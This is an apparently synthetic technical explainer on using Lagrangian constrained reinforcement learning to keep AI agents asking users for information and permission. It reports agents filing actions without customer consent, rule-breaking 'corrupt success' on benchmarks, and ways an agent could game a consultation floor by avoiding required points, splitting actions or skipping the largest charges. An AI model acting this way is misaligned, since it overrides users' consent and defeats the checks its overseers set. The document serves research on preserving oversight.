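# Using Lagrangian Constrained Reinforcement Learning to Keep AI Agents Consulting Their Users

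## What a minimum consultation rate is, and the methods it uses

A minimum consultation rate is a lower limit on how often an AI agent asks its user before continuing, counted over the moments in a task when it should ask. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks repeatedly, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score measures only whether the task is finished, an agent can learn to finish without asking. Constrained reinforcement learning is a possible remedy. The developer sets the minimum in advance, and an adjustable weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, makes asking count for more in training whenever the agent's consultation rate falls below that minimum.

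Suppose a customer tells a shop's customer-service agent that she wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04. The agent's tool for filing returns needs an order number, an item number and a payment method for the refund. The customer has two payment methods on file and has not said which one she wants, so the agent should ask. She names her credit card. The shop's policy also requires her explicit confirmation before the agent files anything, so the agent should describe what it is about to do and wait for a yes. This example adapts a task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer, and adds the second payment method for illustration.

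The task has two required consultation points, where the agent should ask the user before continuing. A miss occurs when the agent continues past one of them without asking. The consultation rate is the share of required consultation points at which the agent asks.

### Asking for information and asking for permission

The agent asks about the payment method to get information and asks before filing to get permission. Each question is a single message to the customer, but the two affect a task-success score very differently.

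In the benchmark, an episode scores 1 if the final database exactly matches the annotators' version and the agent's replies contain the facts the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. The tool rejects payment methods that are not on the customer's file but accepts either of the two that are. If the agent guesses between them, the refund goes to the wrong one half the time and the episode scores 0. Training on this score therefore rewards the agent for asking the customer which payment method to use.

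Now suppose the agent knows the card and files the return without waiting for the customer to confirm. The customer did want to return the bottle, so the database ends up correct. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can break the policy this way and still score 1. Asking for permission doesn't raise the score, and it adds an exchange in which something can go wrong.

To illustrate the size of the difference with invented numbers, suppose an agent that knows the right card and files immediately succeeds 90% of the time. Suppose also that stopping for confirmation lowers that to 88%, because the extra exchange occasionally makes the conversation go wrong.

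| Required consultation point | Expected task reward if the agent asks | If it goes on without asking | Skipping gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which payment method? (information) | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| May I file the return? (permission) | 0.88 | 0.90 | +0.02 |

The skipping gain is the extra task reward the agent expects from continuing without asking. It is very negative for the payment question and slightly positive for the confirmation.

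Asking permission sometimes increases task reward. The customer may notice from the summary that the agent picked the wrong item, or she may change her mind when she hears the amount. But benchmark annotators write tasks with only one possible outcome, which leaves little room for changes of mind, and the value of catching the agent's errors presumably shrinks as it makes fewer of them. If so, more capable agents gain less task reward from asking permission.

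Later versions of the benchmark have closed only part of this gap. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes the scoring of τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor. The October 2025 release still used the database check and the required-output check for retail and airline tasks. The March 2026 release added written statements for a language model to judge, but only 40 of the 114 retail tasks have any, and those statements need not concern confirmation. There is also some evidence that a correct database can hide policy violations. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, reports a finding by Rabinovich and colleagues that 8 to 17% of the calls that changed the database in airline tasks violated policy even when the final database was right. That figure covers all policy violations, so the share due to missing confirmations could be much smaller.

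### Policies, returns and advantages

A policy is the rule by which the agent acts. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) define it in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For the shop's agent, the state is the conversation so far and any tool results, and the actions are messages and tool calls. An episode is one run from the customer's request to the end. A reward is a number the training program assigns to a step. Task reward is the part that scores completing the task, excluding any score for asking. In the example, it is 0 at every step before the last, and then 1 or 0.

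The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted slightly. The expected return, J_R(π), is the average return over the episodes that a policy π would produce, given how tasks and user messages vary.

The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the policy's expected return from that state. Suppose the agent in the table currently asks half the time at each point. At the confirmation, its expected return is 0.89, so asking has an advantage of −0.01 and going on has an advantage of +0.01. At the payment question, its expected return is 0.675, and asking has an advantage of +0.225. Training raises the probability of actions with positive advantage. The push towards skipping the confirmation is about a twentieth as strong as the push towards asking the payment question, but nothing in the task reward counters it, and it recurs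 in batch after batch.

### The constraint and its multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) gives each step a cost as well as a reward, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, state the usual problem as maximising J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is a limit the designer chooses. In their field the cost typically represents a hazard, such as wear on a robot, while for consultation the natural cost is a miss.

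Solving the constrained problem directly is awkward, so most practitioners fold the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how much weight each unit of cost gets. Training looks for the policy that maximizes L and the λ that minimizes it. If the policy's cost exceeds the limit, the term in brackets is positive and a larger λ makes L smaller, so training raises λ, which gives cost more weight in the next round. If the cost is below the limit, training lowers λ, but never below zero. This change to λ after each batch of episodes is called the dual update.

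Wachi and colleagues note that when reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of a weighted combination of the two is the weighted combination of their values. With λ fixed, the agent therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the task reward minus λ times the cost. The method is popular in large part because any standard algorithm can work on this problem.

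The Lagrangian problem has the same solution as the original one only under a set of assumptions called strong duality, and a large neural network trained on noisy batches is not guaranteed to meet them. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for assistants that decide when to interrupt, concludes that when these assumptions fail, the method yields a candidate policy, and someone has to check separately whether it stays within its limits.

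Two algorithms for updating the policy recur throughout the literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects a batch of episodes with the current policy, estimates each action's advantage using a learned model that predicts returns, and adjusts the actions' probabilities accordingly. It clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move far from the old policy based on one batch. PPO-Lagrangian is the same algorithm, except that it subtracts the cost, weighted by λ, from the reward.

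Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the model that predicts returns. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling a group of episodes from the same starting prompt, subtracting the group's mean return from each episode's return, and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's returns. Every action in an episode receives that episode's score as its advantage.

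Suppose a group holds eight attempts at the water bottle return, six with the correct refund and two with the wrong card. Each success gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. If the agent asked for confirmation in only three of the six successful episodes, the algorithm still reinforces all six equally. If all eight attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from the group. Penalizing missed confirmations would separate the confirmed episodes from the others.

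### Floors and ceilings

A floor sets a minimum consultation rate, while a ceiling sets a maximum number of questions. Written as constraints, the two differ by little more than a sign, and constrained reinforcement learning has handled lower limits before. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, each agent's multiplier rises when an observed quantity drops below its threshold, as a floor requires.

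The training program can enforce a ceiling by counting the questions in the transcript, but to enforce a floor it must detect questions the agent did not ask, which requires identifying the required consultation points. An agent can meet any ceiling by asking nothing. It could meet a minimum number of questions by asking pointless ones, so the floor applies to the rate at required consultation points. This still does not prevent unnecessary questions elsewhere.

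Published work that trains agents to ask questions under a constraint has so far set only upper limits on asking. The closest experiment is in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (Rajput and Vogelstein, 2026), which used PPO-Lagrangian to hold a coding model to a budget of questions per episode. Other papers limit questions by different methods. *Learning to Trust* (2025) gives the agent a counter and removes the option of asking once the counter reaches zero. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) maximises task success while keeping requests for help below a set number. *PACT* (2026) uses PPO to train an asking policy for robots that assist people over many days, then applies a daily budget of questions when the robot is in use. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) does use multipliers to cap a customer-service agent's requests for a human, but it rewrites the agent's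 instructions and leaves its weights unchanged.

Four searches of the preprint literature on 5 December 2026 found no training run with a floor. A laboratory may well have done one without publishing it, or described it somewhere other than a preprint. The preference for ceilings is understandable, since questions take up the user's time and an agent that asks about everything is of little use. But because the searches found no run with a floor, claims about how a floor behaves in training are inferences from ceilings and from constrained reinforcement learning in other fields.

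Some published work trains agents to ask more by giving them a fixed bonus. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a model receives +0.3 for a question about a piece of information it lacks and −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the episode, it also receives a reward equal to the share of the missing pieces it asked about. This scheme rewards questions that seek information, but not requests for permission. The developer also sets only the bonus, not the rate of asking that results. With the constraint used by Girgis and colleagues, the designer instead sets a limit on the rate of a behaviour, such as violations in at most 1% of episodes, and training finds the weight needed to meet it.

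### Three difficulties

The best-documented problem is that the multiplier, λ, can oscillate. The dual update adds up past violations, so λ rises while the agent asks too little. Suppose the floor is 95% and the agent starts at 80%. λ peaks when the rate reaches 95%, so the agent keeps learning to ask more and overshoots the floor. λ then falls while the rate is above the floor, and the agent eventually slips back below it. Stooke and colleagues saw this cycle persist throughout training on a simulated robotics task, with the multiplier lagging the constraint cost by a quarter of a cycle. A consultation rate would probably oscillate in the same way, so the released agent's rate would depend on when training stopped.

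A constraint on J_C also holds only on average. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) explains that the budget limits the expected cost of an episode "rather than the cost at every state". Suppose an agent handles 1,000 returns like the one above, each with two required consultation points, and the floor is 95%. The agent may miss 100 of the 2,000 points. Task reward already teaches it to ask about the payment method, so all 100 misses can fall on the confirmation. The agent would then file one return in ten without the customer's approval and still meet the floor. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a similar problem with a Lagrangian agent for balancing a pole. The final version often ended its episodes early, but the averaged constraint signal did not reflect this failure.

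Growth in the task reward is harder to anticipate. In the table, skipping the confirmation gains 0.02, so any λ above 0.02 per miss makes asking the better choice. If the developer multiplies the task reward by ten, and the training code does not rescale it first, the gain becomes 0.20 and the old λ is far too small. This can happen even if the developer leaves the reward alone, since Stooke and colleagues observe that the pressure reward puts on costs can change as the agent learns. The dual update raises λ only after the misses have occurred, and many implementations cap λ. When Dong and colleagues tightened one of their limits, its multiplier rose, then levelled off once their search could no longer find instructions that met the limit.

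## Measuring how training on task success changes the agent's asking

A floor on the consultation rate has no effect if the agent would stay above it anyway. To check this, the developer first trains the agent without the constraint, which amounts to holding λ at zero, and measures the consultation rate during training. If the rate falls below the intended floor, the floor binds. Otherwise it is slack, as the limit on questions was in Rajput and Vogelstein's runs with high budgets.

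### The baseline run

The developer holds some tasks out of training, marks the required consultation points in each, and labels every point as a request for information or for permission. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, at regular intervals. The developer runs each checkpoint on the held-out tasks with the same simulated user and counts the marked points at which the agent asks. The developer also tests the model from before reinforcement learning in the same way, to distinguish points where the agent stopped asking from points where it never asked.

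The two types of point need separate rates. Suppose the shop's agent meets equal numbers of payment questions and confirmations. During training, its rate on payment questions rises from 80% to 98%, and its rate on confirmations falls from 95% to 77%. The combined rate is 87.5% before and after, so a log of the combined rate would show no change.

The log should also include the number of points reached. The confirmation point only arises if the agent gets as far as filing the return. An agent that improves will also get there in harder episodes, and its asking rate can then drop even though its behavior in the easy ones hasn't changed.

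Small samples make the measured rate noisier. If the true rate is 95%, a test with 200 points will usually give a rate between about 92% and 98%, and a test with 1,000 points will usually give one between about 93.6% and 96.4%. These ranges are wider if the agent tends to miss several points in the same episode.

### Losing a question that the reward favours

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) tracked an agent's questions during training in a game they built from shopping dialogues. A customer mentions an item, such as a jacket, and the program lists the items she could mean with their brands, prices, sizes and positions. At each turn the agent either names an item, which ends the episode, or asks about one attribute, which a scripted customer answers truthfully. Naming the right item earns a reward of 1, and naming the wrong one earns −1. Each question subtracts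 0.1, and the agent can ask at most three.

Whenever more than one item still fits, the agent must ask or guess, so each of these moments is a required consultation point for information. The reward strongly favours asking. With two items left, a guess earns 0 on average, while a question that identifies the right item leads to a reward of 0.9. The skipping gain is therefore −0.9, even though the reward includes a small penalty for questions and so isn't purely a task reward.

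Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked no questions in 73.9% of the ambiguous episodes and asked at least one in 51.9% of the episodes that needed none. On the development data, 368 of its first replies counted as questions. Of these, 234 were offers or follow-ups, such as an offer to add something to the cart, and only 6 asked which item the customer meant.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. The examples came from a program that knew the right item and always asked the question that best narrowed the list. After this training, the model asked at least once in every ambiguous test episode and never in an unambiguous one.

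Three reinforcement learning methods started from that model, each run with five random seeds. GRPO worked as described earlier, with four attempts per episode. ArCHer learns to estimate the value of each message, and in this version the estimate is also used to choose between asking and answering. In BACE, the fine-tuned model writes one question and one answer at each turn, and reinforcement learning trains only a small added component that picks between them. The table shows the share of test episodes in which each agent asked exactly as many questions as the episode needed before answering.

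| Training | One question needed (550 episodes) | Two needed (184) | Three or more needed (48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.8% | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| GRPO | 99.2% | 70.2% | 35.0% |
| ArCHer | 98.5% | 64.7% | 34.2% |
| BACE | 97.8% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

The last column includes a few episodes that three questions can't settle. With GRPO and ArCHer, the most common error in the two right-hand columns was answering while two items were still possible.

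GRPO's results varied widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. On one seed, the agent mostly stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 of the 11,035 training episodes. By the end, it still asked a first question every time, but it answered after only that question in 84% of the episodes that needed two or more. Its average reward finished at 0.881, compared with 0.938 for the starting model. Fewer than a tenth of the test episodes need a second question, so a developer watching only the average reward would have seen a modest drop.

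Asking the second question earned a much higher reward than skipping it, so an incentive to skip can't explain this loss. Khebour and Krishnaswamy don't establish the cause, but a plausible one is that GRPO gives each attempt a single advantage, which reinforces or discourages useful and redundant questions together. Only about 9% of the training episodes need more than one question. Once all four attempts at such an episode stop after the first question, there is no example of what a second would have earned, and the update only favours lucky guesses over unlucky ones.

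The size of the effect is uncertain because the development and test results are inconsistent. Judging by the reported averages, one GRPO seed never asked anything in the 960 development episodes, yet all five seeds asked in every ambiguous test episode. Khebour and Krishnaswamy do not explain the difference.

BACE probably kept asking because its training compares the two choices directly. Before reinforcement learning starts, the program tries both answering at once and asking one question before answering, at each state in 150 episodes. The component that picks between them learns from the difference in reward, even at states where the agent would normally have answered. It also keeps trying both choices during reinforcement learning. In all five full runs, over 99% of its decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item remained.

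Shorter BACE runs were much less stable, so a baseline taken from a single checkpoint could be misleading. In one eight-round run, the agent asked at 95% of ambiguous moments before reinforcement learning began. After each successive round, it asked at 96%, 95%, 0%, 21%, 84%, 0%, 4% and 68%. A developer who tested only one checkpoint could have found no problem after round two, or concluded after round six that the agent had stopped asking altogether.

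Repeating a run can also change the result, so a baseline needs several complete runs. Khebour and Krishnaswamy trained four times with that same seed, and the share of ambiguous episodes in which the agent asked nothing ranged from 0% to 53%. The runs differed because some GPU computations vary slightly each time. Khebour and Krishnaswamy had previously abandoned runs whose rate of asking looked wrong before reinforcement learning, but this check didn't predict the outcome. The only run that failed it ended with as high a reward as any, and the run that ended at 53% had passed.

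The log should include needless questions because the consultation rate alone can make a poor checkpoint look excellent. After the first round in another seed, the agent asked at 98% of ambiguous moments, about the highest rate the limit on questions allowed. But it also asked in 98.5% of the episodes that needed no question, and its reward fell from 0.931 to 0.791.

Deciding whether to ask is easier in the game than it would be in a real shop, because an unambiguous episode lists only one item and the agent can tell whether to ask from the length of the list. Even so, the losses in the table occurred, mostly where the agent had to decide whether one answer was enough.

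### Training what to ask but not whether to ask

An agent can also ask too little because it was never trained on when to ask. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write descriptions for an image generator. They removed 1 to 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions and turned the rest into a short request. A user simulator with access to the full description answered the agent's questions. The reward was the share of the removed details that appeared in the agent's final description.

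During training, the program made the agent ask one question per missing detail, unless the simulated user ran out of patience first, and the agent chose only what to ask. When the simulated user answered everything, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the missing details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When no questions were allowed, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from better questions and the answers to them.

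Pranav M R and colleagues then let the agent decide when to stop asking, with a limit of twice as many questions as missing details. With a patient simulated user, the same trained model asked 1.86 fewer questions on average than when the program fixed the number. A second model, trained with simulated users who could quit early, asked 4.78 fewer. Average recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points across the settings. The differences in recovery were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of questions, which fits the view that the agents recovered less because they stopped asking too soon.

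This experiment can't show that the reward taught the agents to stop early, since they never chose when to stop during training. The trained agents asked less than the tasks required, but more than the untrained model, which rarely asked when it was free to choose. A baseline run needs both comparisons, because a developer can blame training for a low rate of asking only if the rate was higher before.

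An agent can also ask fewer questions without consulting its user less. When 76 people used the image assistant, they answered 2.81 questions per round with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the trained model's images came closer to the target. The participants decided when to stop, so the count partly reflects their choices. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), which rewards informative questions, the average number of questions per task fell from 4.2 to 1.3 as the questions became more targeted. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), retail task success rose while the trained questioner asked slightly fewer questions. Counting questions alone would make each case look like a loss of consultation. The consultation rate avoids this error because it depends on the points where the agent should ask, and one good question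 can cover a point that previously took three.

### Does rewarding the outcome erode asking?

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) comes closest to a direct test, comparing training on task success alone with training that also rewards good interaction. The models trained only on task success gradually became worse at interacting with users. They tended to ask many low-quality questions instead of asking about what was blocking the task, and the number of questions did not clearly fall. In a log of required consultation points, this would appear as a falling rate of consultation at those points and a rising number of needless questions.

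*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewarded the agent's questions instead of task success. The agent, also based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, handled requests such as booking a hotel or a table. One part of the reward depended on whether the agent marked its reasoning and its question in the required format. The other part was a second language model's grade of the question, based on criteria such as whether it addressed the missing information and moved the task forward.

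With SpeakRL, task success rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, reached only 28.8%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse examples, reached 45.7%, but its results varied too much for the gap between it and SpeakRL to be meaningful. In each DPO pair, the better conversation included the clarifying question, and the worse one pursued the same goal without it and failed. The two methods that taught the agent what happens when it skips a question, or what a good question looks like, performed about equally well and far better than imitation alone.

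In these bookings, asking and succeeding went together. If better questions raise success this much, a reward for success should also favour asking them, provided training assigns credit correctly. The evidence is limited because Acikgoz and colleagues tested on the same part of the booking dataset that they used to build their training conversations, and their reward does not penalise needless questions. They also report success and length, but not the share of necessary questions that the agent asked.

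The claim that outcome reward erodes asking is therefore too broad when applied to questions that seek information. Agents can still stop asking such questions, as happened in the GRPO run, but this comes from faults in learning that better credit assignment might fix. A bonus for good questions may not fix them by itself. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) points out that its reward for informative questions gives no signal when an attempt contains no such questions.

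### Permission

The claim is most plausible for requests for permission, where the user's answer usually doesn't change the score. No experiment described here trained an agent on task success and tracked how often it asked for permission, so the support for the claim comes from the incentive and from tests of agents that had already been trained.

In many cases, agents in those tests reach a correct result by breaking mandatory rules, which *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls "corrupt success". *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 episodes in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had earned a perfect score on τ²-bench, whose scoring did not check confirmations at that time. The agent had broken at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%), but the rules covered much more than confirmation. In eleven of the violations, for example, the agent did arithmetic in the text instead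 of calling the required calculator.

Newer models do this too. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients over long tasks. The agent achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those. Most of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases (81.6%) and broke a rule in 36% of its completed runs. Across all models, the share of completed runs with a violation rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest.

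The Claude Opus 5 result can't show whether training on task success makes an agent less likely to ask permission, because a test of a finished model can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of its earlier training, its instructions or the software around it. The rise with difficulty may reflect that harder cases contain more rules to break. Product design also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reviewed existing systems and found that agents typically run from start to finish, with users inspecting only the final result.

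The same limit would apply to a confirmation rate in a system card, the report a developer publishes about a model. To isolate the effect of training, the developer would have to give the rate before and after reinforcement learning, on the same tasks and with the same instructions. The baseline run provides this comparison.

Its result will depend on the training settings. Many training programs charge the agent for moving away from its starting policy. The charge is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single choice between asking and going on, the policy that maximises expected reward minus this charge satisfies

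odds of asking = starting odds × exp(−g/β)

where g is the skipping gain. To illustrate, suppose the shop's agent starts out asking for confirmation 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1, and g is 0.02 as in the earlier table. The table below shows where its rate would settle.

| β | Long-run confirmation rate | A floor of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 92% | slack |
| 0.01 | 72% | binds |
| 0 (no charge) | approaches 0% | binds |

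Khebour and Krishnaswamy used a KL coefficient of 0.04 for GRPO, while Acikgoz and colleagues and Pranav M R and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. The calculation also assumes that the training code doesn't scale the reward, but GRPO normally does. Even so, the calculation suggests that a developer should run the baseline with the settings planned for the constrained run, and repeat it if those settings change.

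Without the charge, the decline could still take a long time to appear. Suppose the payment question and the confirmation come up equally often, and each has its own adjustable parameter, trained with exact updates of the same step size. The speed of learning is then proportional to the size of the skipping gain, which is 0.45 for the payment question and 0.02 for the confirmation. If the agent takes 100 updates to go from asking about payment half the time to asking 90% of the time, its confirmation rate would take about 2,250 updates to fall from 90% to 50%. Task reward would have levelled off long before then, so a baseline run stopped at that point could show a high confirmation rate that longer training would sharply reduce.

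## Writing the minimum rate as a constraint

When the baseline run shows that the floor binds, the developer has to write it as a constraint for training. A constraint in a CMDP limits an expected sum over the steps of an episode, but a consultation rate is a ratio, so the developer must first rearrange it into that form.

### From a rate to a sum

Let m_t be 1 if step t is a required consultation point and 0 otherwise. Let a_t be 1 if the agent asks at step t and 0 if it goes on. Over many episodes, the consultation rate is the expected number of required points at which the agent asks, divided by the expected number it reaches. A floor of ρ therefore requires

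E[Σ m_t a_t] / E[Σ m_t] ≥ ρ

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the terms gives

E[Σ m_t (a_t − ρ)] ≥ 0

Each term now depends only on one step's state and action, as a CMDP requires. With a floor of 90%, the agent adds 0.1 each time it asks at a required point and subtracts 0.9 each time it fails to, so it takes nine questions to offset one miss. Other steps add nothing, whatever the agent does. Reversing the sign gives the usual form, in which a cost must not exceed a limit. The cost is m_t(ρ − a_t) and the limit d is 0.

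For example, if a batch of 1,000 episodes has 400 required points and the agent asks at 340 of them, the sum is 340 × 0.1 − 60 × 0.9 = −20. The agent is 20 questions short of the 360 it needs, so the dual update raises λ.

The constraint pools required points across episodes, so episodes with more of them carry more weight. If the agent asks at the only required point in one episode and at none of the nine in another, its pooled rate is 10%, while the average of the two episodes' rates is 50%.

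### Why a minimum number of questions falls short

A simpler constraint would set a minimum average number of questions per episode, but the agent could meet it with irrelevant questions. In the batch above, the minimum would be 0.36, or 360 questions in 1,000 episodes. The agent could reach that by opening 360 conversations with a question about the customer's day, even if it missed all 400 required points.

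A count also goes out of date when the tasks change. If later tasks contain 600 required points per 1,000 episodes, 0.36 questions per episode covers only 60% of them.

The constraint also requires deciding how to count questions. Rajput and Vogelstein had their user simulator count the separate questions in each message, because an agent with a limited budget gains by packing several questions into one message. Under a minimum rate, the agent instead gains by splitting one question into three.

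The closest published floor, in *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025), applies to a different behaviour. The paper describes training a model that answers questions about images and videos and can zoom in or pick out a frame. When only correct answers were rewarded, the model used these operations less and less, because it was clumsy with them at first and could answer many of the questions without them. Su and colleagues therefore required the model to use an operation in at least a set share of its attempts at each training question. This floor makes the model practise, as intended, but it doesn't distinguish questions that need a closer look from those that don't. A consultation floor has to distinguish cases where the agent should consult the user from cases where it needn't.

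### Costs that count events

Constraints are easier to set when the cost is an indicator, equal to 1 at each step where the agent shows a given behaviour and 0 otherwise. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) used such costs to train video game characters in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum level 99% of the time.

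The expected total of an indicator cost is a rescaled probability:

J_C(π) = Z × Pr(the agent shows the behaviour at a given step)

Here Z is the sum of the discount weights over the episode. Dividing the limit by Z turns it into a rate between 0 and 1, so the designer can write "at most 1% of steps in lava" directly. With other kinds of cost, a designer may first have to train an agent without the constraint to find out what values the cost takes. The designer can choose a minimum consultation rate without such a run, but still needs one to check whether the constraint binds.

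Roy and colleagues invert the indicator for a behaviour the designer wants. A requirement to look at the marker at least 90% of the time becomes a 10% limit on the time spent not looking at it. A miss is also an inverted indicator, since it equals 1 when the agent fails to ask at a required point.

Roy and colleagues' rates are shares of all steps, whereas the consultation rate is a share of the points where consultation is required. If the 1,000 episodes above contain 10,000 steps, the 40 misses that a 90% floor allows are 0.4% of all steps. Under a 0.4% limit, an agent that doubled the length of its conversations could miss 80 required points. The constraint with m_t avoids this because extra steps add nothing to the sum.

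In practice, Roy and colleagues average each cost over a batch and give every step equal weight. A consultation constraint also needs equal weights, because confirmations usually come near the end of a conversation. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a confirmation ten steps in would count only about a third as much as a question at the start.

### Changing which points the agent reaches

Roy and colleagues warn that bonuses and penalties can change how long an episode lasts. An agent that gets a bonus at each step may delay finishing to collect more, and one that gets a penalty at each step may end the episode as soon as it can. They recommend inverting the indicator partly because this lets the designer enforce the opposite behaviour without turning a penalty into a bonus.

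A consultation constraint can create both incentives, because asking at a required point adds a little to the agent's reward and failing to ask subtracts a lot. The agent can raise its rate by avoiding required points where it would otherwise fail to ask. Suppose it confirms 80 of 100 returns and files the other 20 without asking. If it instead hands 12 of those 20 customers to a human colleague, it reaches only 88 confirmation points and asks at 80 of them. Its rate rises from 80% to 91%, which meets the 90% floor even though it asks no more often than before.

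In the shop this would rarely benefit the agent, because handing a customer over forfeits a task reward of about 0.9, while asking for confirmation reduces the reward by 0.02. The danger is greater where the agent can avoid asking with little loss of reward, such as by issuing store credit if the shop's policy doesn't require confirmation for that.

The agent can also create required points where asking is easy. If it splits a return of ten items into ten filings and confirms each one, it earns 1.0 towards the constraint instead of 0.1. The extra 0.9 offsets one miss elsewhere. A developer who logs the number of required points per episode and compares it with the baseline run would detect either tactic.

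### The multiplier as a price

With λ fixed, the training program adds λm_t(a_t − ρ) to the reward at each step. At a required point, the agent compares

- asking: expected task reward after asking, plus λ(1 − ρ)
- going on: expected task reward after going on, minus λρ

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels ρ and leaves λ − g as the advantage of asking over going on, where g is the skipping gain. The agent does better by asking wherever λ is larger than g. In effect, λ is a penalty for each miss. The floor affects only the dual update, which raises λ until enough required points have a skipping gain below λ.

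In this invented example, a shop trains its agent to sell extras such as warranties and delivery upgrades. The task reward counts every charge, whether or not the customer agreed, and the agent should ask permission before each one. Five kinds of charge come up equally often. Four are worth 1 each in task reward, and customers who are asked decline them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. The fifth is worth 4, and customers decline it half the time. Asking loses the reward whenever the customer declines, so skipping the question gains the agent an average of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0 respectively.

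| λ | Skipping gains of the charges the agent asks about | Consultation rate | Task reward given up per five charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | none | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 60% | 0.6 |
| 0.4 to 2.0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 80% | 1.0 |
| above 2.0 | all five | 100% | 3.0 |

With a floor of 80%, λ rises past 0.4 and the agent asks about the four small charges. The floor lets it skip asking about one charge in five, and it skips the large one. No other policy that meets the floor gives up less task reward. If the agent instead skipped asking about the charge with a gain of 0.1, it would give up 2.9 rather than 1.0. The floor therefore leaves the largest charge unprotected, although customers refuse that charge most often. Its size and its refusal rate both increase the task reward the agent would give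 up by asking about it.

Raising the minimum to 90% would increase λ to 2.0, five times the value that was enough for 80%. At that value, asking about the large charge and proceeding without asking are equally good, and the agent meets the minimum exactly by asking about that charge half the time. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose at random like this, which an ordinary reinforcement learning problem never requires. If the training code caps λ at 1, the rate stays at 80% however long training runs.

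Tests should sample replies the same way the released agent will. Rajput and Vogelstein evaluated their policies with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next word. This could make a policy that asks 60% of the time appear to ask every time, and one that asks 40% of the time appear never to ask.

### The same rule under a ceiling

In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove a result with the same structure for a model that makes some predictions itself and passes the rest to human experts, with a cap on the share it passes on. For a given model, the best policy passes on a case when the model's expected error exceeds the human's by more than a threshold. This threshold comes from minimising the cap's Lagrangian, so it plays the same role as λ. The result covers separate predictions rather than conversations in which one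 step affects the next.

Under a ceiling, this rule is usually what the developer wants, because it lets the model use a scarce resource where it helps most. *LACONIC* (2026), which limits the length of a model's answers, applies the limit to the average so that the model can use more words on an olympiad problem than on simple arithmetic. Rajput and Vogelstein's agents with tight question budgets asked fewer questions overall than the untrained model, but asked more of them about programming tasks with several flaws in the instructions. The agents had no direct training signal for where to ask their questions.

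A minimum rate instead limits how often the agent may skip asking. The agent will skip where doing so gains it the most task reward. This does little harm for questions that seek information, since skipping them usually lowers task reward. For requests for permission, the agent may skip the wrong ones, as with the large charge.

The developer can limit this by setting several floors. In the shop that handles returns, a separate floor for confirmations would stop the agent from using all its permitted misses on them. Another floor for large charges, with its own multiplier, would set a penalty of 2.0 for each miss on a large charge without raising the penalty for missing a small one.

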